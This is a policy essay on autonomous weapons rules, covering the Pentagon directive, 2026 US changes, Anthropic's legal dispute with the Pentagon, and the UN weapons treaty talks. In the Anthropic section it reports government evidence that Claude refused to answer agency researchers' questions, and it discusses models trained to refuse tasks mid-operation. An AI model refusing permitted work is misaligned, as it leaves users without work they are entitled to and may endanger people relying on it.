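The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let the people in charge of them use "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they apply force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack. A commander who sets the area, the hour and the type of target may have exercised enough judgment, even if software picks the specific vehicle to attack.

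The Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase unclear when it revised the directive. CNAS (2023) notes that the phrase has long been central to the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant. There is a practical case for flexible wording, because some attacks leave much less time for judgement than others. But it also lets officials who want a weapon argue that very little judgement is appropriate for it.

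The directive is more precise about testing. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further instructions. Operators need a display they can easily understand and a clear way to switch functions off. Testers must also look for unanticipated "emergent" behaviour, which matters especially for swarms because individually predictable drones may behave unpredictably together. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but the directive gives no figure for those levels.

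Most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or operating environment change substantially. Gerald Mako warns in Small Wars Journal that a software update could greatly expand a weapon's abilities within a week, while military procurement still assumes that a weapon will change little during its life. The requirement for a new review partly addresses this problem, although someone still has to decide whether an update is substantial.

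The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review: those that attack only targets an operator has selected, two kinds of supervised defensive weapons, and non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, used against equipment. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for any other weapon. The waiver does not remove the separate requirements for testing, a legal review and appropriate human judgement. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver and does not require the Pentagon to announce it.

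### Three hypothetical weapons

If a drone operator marks a lorry on her screen and software steers the drone into it, the directive classes the drone as semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review. The same applies if she marks a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, and the drones divide the tanks among themselves. If she told them to attack any tank of a certain model, they would be autonomous weapons, because a model of tank is a type of target and not a specific group. A drone that can work in both ways needs the review even if its operators nearly always choose the targets.

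A radar-guided gun at an airbase could be set to fire at incoming drones unless its operator stops it. The gun would be an autonomous weapon under the directive, but it would be exempt from senior review because an operator supervises it, it targets objects rather than people, and it defends a staffed base against attacks that leave little time to respond. It would lose the exemption if the army also set it to fire at the soldiers launching the drones.

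The Patriot batteries of 2003 show the risk in this exemption, which depends on what the military intends a weapon to attack. If the directive had existed then, it would probably have exempted the Patriot's automatic mode, because the Army intended that mode for use against missiles. But the software misidentified aircraft as missiles.

The Pentagon has since tried to speed up approval of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. These rules are sensible for a base under attack, but they would be dangerous if officials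 treated a gun tested in an empty desert as already cleared for use beside a civilian airport.

The third weapon is a swarm that searches a wood for enemy soldiers and attacks those it finds, without anyone reviewing the targets. None of the exemptions applies. Letting an operator stop the attack would not change this, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence against objects. The senior officials would have to confirm, among other things, that its design and the plan for using it account for the risk to people who are not targets. Lawyers would have to find the swarm consistent with the law of war, which would be difficult if its software could not recognise surrender.

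But the directive does not prohibit the swarm. If the officials and lawyers were satisfied, the drones could, in the Pentagon's view, lawfully kill people nobody had looked at. The "appropriate" human judgement would then be the choice of which wood to attack, when to attack it and what description the drones should use to identify a soldier.

| | Drone attacking a lorry its operator chose | Gun defending an airbase | Swarm searching for soldiers |
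|---|---|---|---|
| Class in the directive | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
| Does a person choose each target? | Yes | No, but an operator can stop the attack | No |
| Senior review | No | No | Twice, unless waived |
| Testing and legal review | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Changes in Washington in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026 in a memorandum known as NSPM-11. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and must then review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late November, though it may have written one. According to Mondaq, the update could radically change American policy. On the new version's content, AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use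 of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports only that it must take account of AI's growing capabilities and that AI systems must respect the chain of command.

The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and foresees a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used for drones, human supervision would replace human approval. The doctrine adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines without providing them.

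A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may be how American forces use AI now, but the directive doesn't require it, so a future secretary could end the practice without breaking the rule.

Mako wants the Pentagon to issue guidance on when commanders may take people out of the decision, particularly under heavy jamming, when "appropriate" is hardest to interpret. If the link fails, one commander may think choosing the search area was enough, while another may call off the attack.

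### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon and wanted its contract to bar their use in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. AP reports that Hegseth insisted the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. The directive allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit on its models than the government had set for all weapons.

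The dispute broke out in February 2026, when Trump tried to stop every federal agency from using Claude and Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Hegseth's formal decision of 3 March rested on part of Title 10, the code governing the armed forces, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, which reached opposite results.

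In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled the designation under Title 10 unlawful. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under FASCSA by two votes to one. Steptoe writes that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic said a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. *Federal court says Pentagon can label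 Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but considered its motives irrelevant under this law. They did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because they read Title 10, unlike FASCSA, as requiring a bad motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law. The ruling allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using Anthropic's products on Pentagon work. It does not bar those products from the rest of the federal government.

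Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

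Two days later the petition was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but the split between the judges and the conflict over motive at least give the court reasons to consider the case.

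### Can a supplier's terms replace public rules?

A supplier can refuse uses that public rules allow, and it may know better than its customer how often its software makes mistakes. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, the terms would have kept Claude out of weapons that attack without human approval, even if the senior reviewers had allowed those weapons.

But those terms would have covered only one company's models. The Pentagon could still build the weapon with another company's software, or its own. The terms would be much more effective if every capable supplier insisted on them, but then a few companies would be limiting national defence in a way that voters could not change. The companies could also drop the terms if they needed the money or their owners changed.

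Contract terms are also hard to enforce. A company usually cannot see how an army uses its software in a secret operation, so it must either trust the customer or train the model to refuse prohibited tasks. A refusal can be dangerous, for example if a model helping to direct an airbase's defences stops responding during an attack. The court's majority was right to take this danger seriously. Agreeing on the limits beforehand reduces it, because commanders can then plan to use something else, but it may still be hard to predict which tasks a model will refuse.

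NSPM-11 leaves suppliers with much less power to enforce such limits. Mondaq reports that agencies must use contract clauses to ensure that no company can block their use of an AI system, disable it or materially change it. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A supplier might still obtain a written promise about autonomous weapons, but it might not find out if the Pentagon broke that promise, and if it did find out, it could do little except sue.

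A court victory for Anthropic would not limit autonomous weapons either, since the case is about when the Pentagon may exclude a supplier. It would protect companies that refuse the Pentagon's demands. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that the company argues the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for such refusals. That protection would be worth having, but a rule that applies to every weapon has to come from the government. A law passed by Congress would be harder to change than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

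### Ukraine's reported ban

Mako writes that Ukraine "prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of target interception" and officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He cites no law, decree or military order as the basis for the ban. It is unclear whether the ban applies to manufacturers and to tests, such as the one reported near Chasiv Yar, or only to units in combat.

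Taken literally, Mako's wording would forbid terminal guidance, which works in that final stage and which Ukrainian units use openly. Either the actual rule is narrower or units break it every day. The version reported by 24tv.ua, under which AI may not make the final decision to attack, is more plausible. Terminal guidance complies with it because the pilot has already chosen the target. Even this version needs an exception for interceptors such as Octopus, which destroy incoming drones without approval for each target.

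Ukrainian officials have spoken of talks with defence companies about relaxing the rules, but it is not publicly known how far the talks have gone or what might replace the ban.

Ukraine has a strong reason to consider exceptions to its ban, because it is short of soldiers and Russian jamming cuts the links to its drones. An exception for radars and missile launchers in areas with few civilians would bring much of the military benefit. Allowing attacks on soldiers would be far more dangerous, especially where front lines move and civilians remain in their homes. If the ban exists only in an unpublished order, the government could make either exception without telling anyone outside the armed forces, and outsiders would have no written rule to judge a later attack by.

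### The report about Britain

The claim that Britain may drop its requirement that people choose targets is unconfirmed. The website aicatalog.pages.dev states that British defence officials are "considering lifting" the requirement, but attributes this only to "reports". The claim may have come from the Financial Times. The last line of *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, on the Russian regional news site 72news.ru, cites that newspaper as reporting that Britain may let AI choose targets in war. Neither site quotes a British official or document.

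Even if the Financial Times did publish such a report, it would be much weaker evidence than a statement to Parliament or a revised policy from the Ministry of Defence, because officials often consider policies that ministers later reject.

Britain's earlier assurances leave more room for such a change than they seem to. In 2017 the ministry said it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but it defined "autonomous" so narrowly that a drone that searches for a certain type of tank would not have qualified. Britain could have built one without breaking its word. A new policy would therefore need to specify whether people must choose each vehicle or only the type of vehicle, and whether different rules apply to attacks on people.

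A change in Britain's rules could also affect its allies. Mako recommends that the United States agree on shared definitions and limits with its allies in NATO and the Indo-Pacific. Otherwise, in a joint operation, one country's drones might attack targets that another country's rules require a person to approve.

### Two American proposals

Two American authors have proposed clearer rules for human control. Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College, wants the Pentagon to adopt his four pillars (certification, authority, restriction and accountability) as principles for using lethal autonomous weapons. The pillars would mostly change what happens after a weapon passes its reviews. The directive already tells commanders to use weapons with appropriate care and in line with their testing and approval, but most of its detailed requirements concern design, testing and approval. Under the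 pillars, a commander sending out the swarm would need to know who may release it, where it may search, and what records investigators would need afterwards.

In *The End of the Loop*, an article in Georgetown's national security law journal, US Army lawyer Major Jason DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop. The answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes switching it on and steering the car. If the process covers only the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, she is on the loop, watching a machine control both. The same problem arises when a fighter pilot gives a general order to an unmanned aircraft flying beside him.

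His more serious objection is that "in the loop" sets no minimum standard for a person's involvement. An operator with six seconds per target is in the loop, and so is one with an hour and several independent sources. Officials can therefore add a person without adding much control. The 2003 Patriot shootings, which people had the authority to stop, support this objection. The phrase also draws attention away from earlier decisions, such as how developers trained the software and what commanders told it to look for.

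DiNapoli would replace the idea of a human in the loop with meaningful human control over developing, selecting and attacking targets. People could exercise this control at several stages, so they would not necessarily have to approve every attack. He argues that the Pentagon already applies such a standard in practice, but through scattered rules. He also says that AI used in developing targets is poorly regulated. The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system, so it might not apply to a program that proposes thousands of targets for people to approve, even if the program's mistakes led the army to bomb the wrong houses.

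The two proposals could work together, with Deveraux's pillars assigning duties to particular people and DiNapoli's standard helping to determine whether those people had enough control. Both would still require difficult decisions about the swarm in the wood. A general with the proper authority could release a certified swarm into a small area and keep complete records, and the swarm could still kill a soldier trying to surrender. The result of DiNapoli's baseline test for meaningful control would depend on how strictly the Pentagon applied it. If choosing the wood and the hour were enough to pass, a "meaningful" standard would permit the same attack that "appropriate" does now.

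## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on its own, Ukraine could relax its reported ban without announcing it, and neither set of rules binds other armies. Governments that want common limits have mostly sought them through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. It bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, with detailed rules in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Treaty supporters want to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

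The parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support. The rule helps keep the major military powers in the talks, because nobody can outvote them, but Human Rights Watch accuses some states of "weaponizing" it. According to Reaching Critical Will, the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted only 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate.

### What the expert group agreed

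The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. Two years later they decided to set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much control a person must have.

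In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that opposed a treaty could help draft the elements without committing themselves to one. The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

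The December 2025 draft elements from the GGE on LAWS begin by describing an autonomous weapons system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can find and attack a target by itself. Because the agreed description depends on what a system can do, it seems to cover a drone with a self-targeting mode even if its operators normally choose the targets.

Other elements deal with the law, human control, ways of reducing risk, and responsibility. Under these elements, people must exercise control and judgement so that each use of the weapon complies with the law. At a preparatory meeting in September, Italy said people can exercise this control "directly or indirectly". If choosing a search area and a target description before launch counts as indirect control, the elements may allow much the same attacks as the American directive.

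The group gave up several stronger provisions to reach consensus. The July draft would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also have required the weapons to be predictable and reliable, and their operation to be traceable and explainable. The ICRC had called both provisions essential. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, Brazil said the final text had diluted the prohibitions and dropped the references to predictability, reliability and traceability. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

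In den Bosch had removed another paragraph himself the day before the group adopted its report. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes the session in which he explained why. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. So he left the subject, which Austria said included manufacturing, for possible future negotiations.

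Türkiye, where the company STM makes the Kargu-2, attached conditions to its agreement. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, it said that the text's references to control and judgement created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty.

### The General Assembly vote and the November conference

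In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The resolution needed only a majority, and 163 states voted for it. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five that voted against it: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The other 25 of the UN's 193 members abstained or did not vote.

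This was a stronger call than the UN General Assembly had made in 2025, when it asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". But such resolutions do not bind states, and a government that votes for negotiations has not promised to accept any resulting treaty.

Support had also grown within the CCW. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate from the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week of March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. By August, 66 of these states were CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. They made up about half of the convention's members, all of which must agree for there to be consensus.

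The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November, after negotiations ran through the night. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits by drawing out the talks.

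The states compromised by giving the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Because the parties still decide by consensus, the governments that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 could also block a protocol in 2028.

Press accounts differ on what the states agreed to do. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) describes a weakened pledge to hold further discussions. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni, says that the states chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". That article relies on RTS, a French-language broadcaster, so "develop" is probably a translation. Anews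 quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the states have a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, and Thöni also speaks of its "elaboration". The group therefore has a mandate to draft an instrument, which goes further than discussion, but no government has agreed to negotiate a treaty.

Nakamitsu and Thöni called this a "significant achievement". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Human Rights Watch and its allies had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The outcome is closer to what the United States requested in September, when it said the group would almost certainly need several years and more sessions in each year.

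Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how well states complied with the existing protocols, which Nakamitsu called "very unfortunate". According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots complained that states had excluded observers and campaigners from many of the discussions. Their exclusion makes it harder for outsiders to tell which governments weakened the mandate.

### What governments say they want

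At the preparatory meeting, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said that autonomous weapons have large advantages for complying with the law. It also said that human control is important, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. Under that approach, a government could count almost any human involvement as control.

In its speech, the United States praised the group's agreement on human control and judgement. It wanted more work on how existing law applies and on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, and it proposed that governments voluntarily exchange information about their practice. It didn't rule out an instrument. But Al-Monitor (2026), carrying a Reuters report from March, lists the United States with Russia among the states that oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient.

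In a brief statement, China supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone, without saying whether the rules should be binding. It did not vote against the October resolution. Israel was one of the five states that did, and it also opposed the treaty proposal in November, but its reasons are not clear from either position. Ukraine was among the countries that "supported or allowed" a protocol, according to LB.ua's summary of The Guardian's report. Ukraine could have done so and still wanted an exception for attacks on Russian equipment.

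Treaty supporters are also divided. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Brazil said merely extending the group's discussions would be unacceptable. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments. South Africa supports negotiations but warned against moving them outside the CCW. India favoured more deliberation and did not want states to stigmatise emerging technologies.

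### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC wants to ban those whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the place and duration of use, and require human supervision.

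In its August working paper, the ICRC proposes a ban on targeting people that would prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target description represents a person. The ICRC fears that police forces would use such weapons if armies developed them, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. A second proposed clause would limit autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature.

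A swarm that attacks radars could satisfy these rules if its software recognised only military radars. Software that homed in on any radar signal would not satisfy them, because airports and weather services have radars too. The commander would have to confine the swarm to an area and a period for which staff could predict what it might attack. Testing the drones one at a time would not show that the group was predictable, since one drone could pass a mistaken identification to the others. The commander would still have to consider the radar's crew and anyone living nearby.

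Supervision is harder to arrange because radars are often in areas of heavy jamming. A treaty that required a working link throughout the attack would rule out the attacks for which armies have the best reason to want autonomy. If it required supervision only when feasible, a commander could launch into heavy jamming and claim that supervision had been impossible. A reasonable compromise would let a swarm that lost its link continue for only a few minutes within a much smaller area, then require it to abandon the attack. The swarm could still hit an ambulance that arrived during those minutes.

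The proposal would ban a swarm that searches for soldiers, however accurate its software and however small the area. Letting an operator stop the attack would not make the swarm lawful, because the drones would still select people by themselves. If an operator had to choose each soldier before the drones attacked, the weapon would no longer be autonomous under the Red Cross definition, and the ban would not apply. Negotiators would then need to stop armies from avoiding the ban by rushing approvals, at six seconds per target.

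| What the swarm searches for | Under the Red Cross proposal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Military radars | Permitted within limits on place, time and supervision | People nearby, and what the drones do when the link fails |
| Commercial fuel tanks that supply an army | Forbidden, because they are military only through their use | An army loses some autonomous attacks that may be lawful today |
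| Soldiers | Forbidden | Approvals too quick to involve real judgement |

The rule on fuel tanks would have covered the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, if its software was looking for propane tanks at a petrol station. It might also forbid some of the attacks on fuel storage in Crimea that Fedorov described as tests of Ukraine's system. An army could still attack a fuel depot if a person had chosen the weapon's target.

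### Does existing law suffice?

Governments that oppose a treaty have a reasonable argument. The law already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. The Zaporizhzhia strike appears to have broken that law, and another treaty might not have deterred commanders who were willing to attack petrol stations. Detailed rules could also become outdated, or forbid weapons that would reduce civilian deaths.

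States disagree about what existing law requires of someone who launches an autonomous weapon. The United States wants the group to spend more time on this question, and on when a modified system needs a new review. Non-binding guidance could settle some of these questions. If it doesn't, Austria expects "a myriad of national approaches", in which one army treats choosing the search area as enough control while its ally requires approval for each target.

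"Existing law" also differs between states. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the duties to verify targets and review new weapons, though many of its rules bind them as customary law. Türkiye said that the elements apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations. A new protocol would give all its members the same written duties.

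The claim that existing law suffices is weakest for attacks on people. Armies may lawfully kill enemy soldiers who are still fighting, so existing law contains no general ban on letting a machine select them. Anyone persuaded by the arguments about surrender, misidentification and dignity therefore has to support a new rule. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent, because it banned the weapons before armies had used them widely. That ban was easier to agree on because armies had much less to gain from blinding lasers than they expect to gain from autonomy.

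### How could anyone verify a treaty?

Inspectors can count missiles or find a stockpile of mines, but counting drones would reveal little about whether they are autonomous, because the same camera and computer can steer a drone to a target that a pilot has chosen or search for a target on their own. The difference may be a software setting, and an army could show an inspector the permitted software and install another version later that day.

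Examining the weapon's code would help, but governments would resist this because the code could reveal how to deceive the weapon. Türkiye put on record that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data. Even with the code, an inspector might misunderstand its purpose. A program that recognises people may be there to attack them, or to call off an attack on a radar when people are nearby.

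Investigators would therefore depend largely on what they found after attacks, when video might be missing and computers destroyed. A small violation could stay secret, since the public did not learn of the reported test at Chasiv Yar for two years. Large-scale use would be harder to hide, because hundreds of soldiers would know how their unit used the weapon. The enemy would also recover drones that had failed to explode, much as Ukrainian investigators recovered computers from Russian ones.

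A treaty could make cheating easier to detect by requiring armies to keep a secure record of each launch, including the software version, the target description and the search area. Investigators could compare the record with recovered drones. States would probably not open these records to an enemy during a war, but national courts and allies might obtain them. The group removed the reference to traceability from its elements, so the CCW is less likely to adopt such a requirement.

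Imperfect verification weakens the case for a treaty but does not defeat it. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors. A ban would still affect what manufacturers can openly sell, what officers train for and what allies agree to supply. It would protect much less against a government that expected autonomous weapons to determine who won a war and believed its enemy was already cheating.

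### A treaty outside the consensus process

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots identified the General Assembly as a place to start negotiations if the CCW could not agree. A majority there could launch negotiations, and opposing states could not veto the text. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines left the CCW process and completed their own treaty in 1997. Panama has suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of parties can convene a conference on a new protocol, but adopting the protocol there would probably still require consensus.

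Singapore raised the main objection at the preparatory meeting, saying that if the states best able to build these weapons stay out of a treaty, "it would then hardly be considered effective". The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, and China might too. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave it because of the threat from Russia. States facing a stronger army might abandon limits on autonomous weapons for the same reason.

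A treaty without the major powers would still bind perhaps 100 countries, including some that buy drones or make parts for them. Their armies would find it harder to take part in joint operations that used banned weapons. The treaty could also discourage sales to governments that might use the weapons for policing. The longer states wait for consensus, the more armies will have bought and trained with these weapons, and those armies will be less willing to give them up. In den Bosch warned in March that states might act too late and let the technology overtake them.

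The argument for negotiating outside the CCW is stronger for a ban on targeting people than for rules on attacking radars. A ban is simpler to write, and armies would lose less by accepting it, because they could still use piloted drones. Rules on radars need agreement on supervision under jamming, testing and search areas, and would achieve little unless the armies most likely to launch such attacks accepted them. Supporters could negotiate the ban elsewhere while the expert group works on the other rules until 2028. But Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and it might respond by refusing to cooperate with the group at all.
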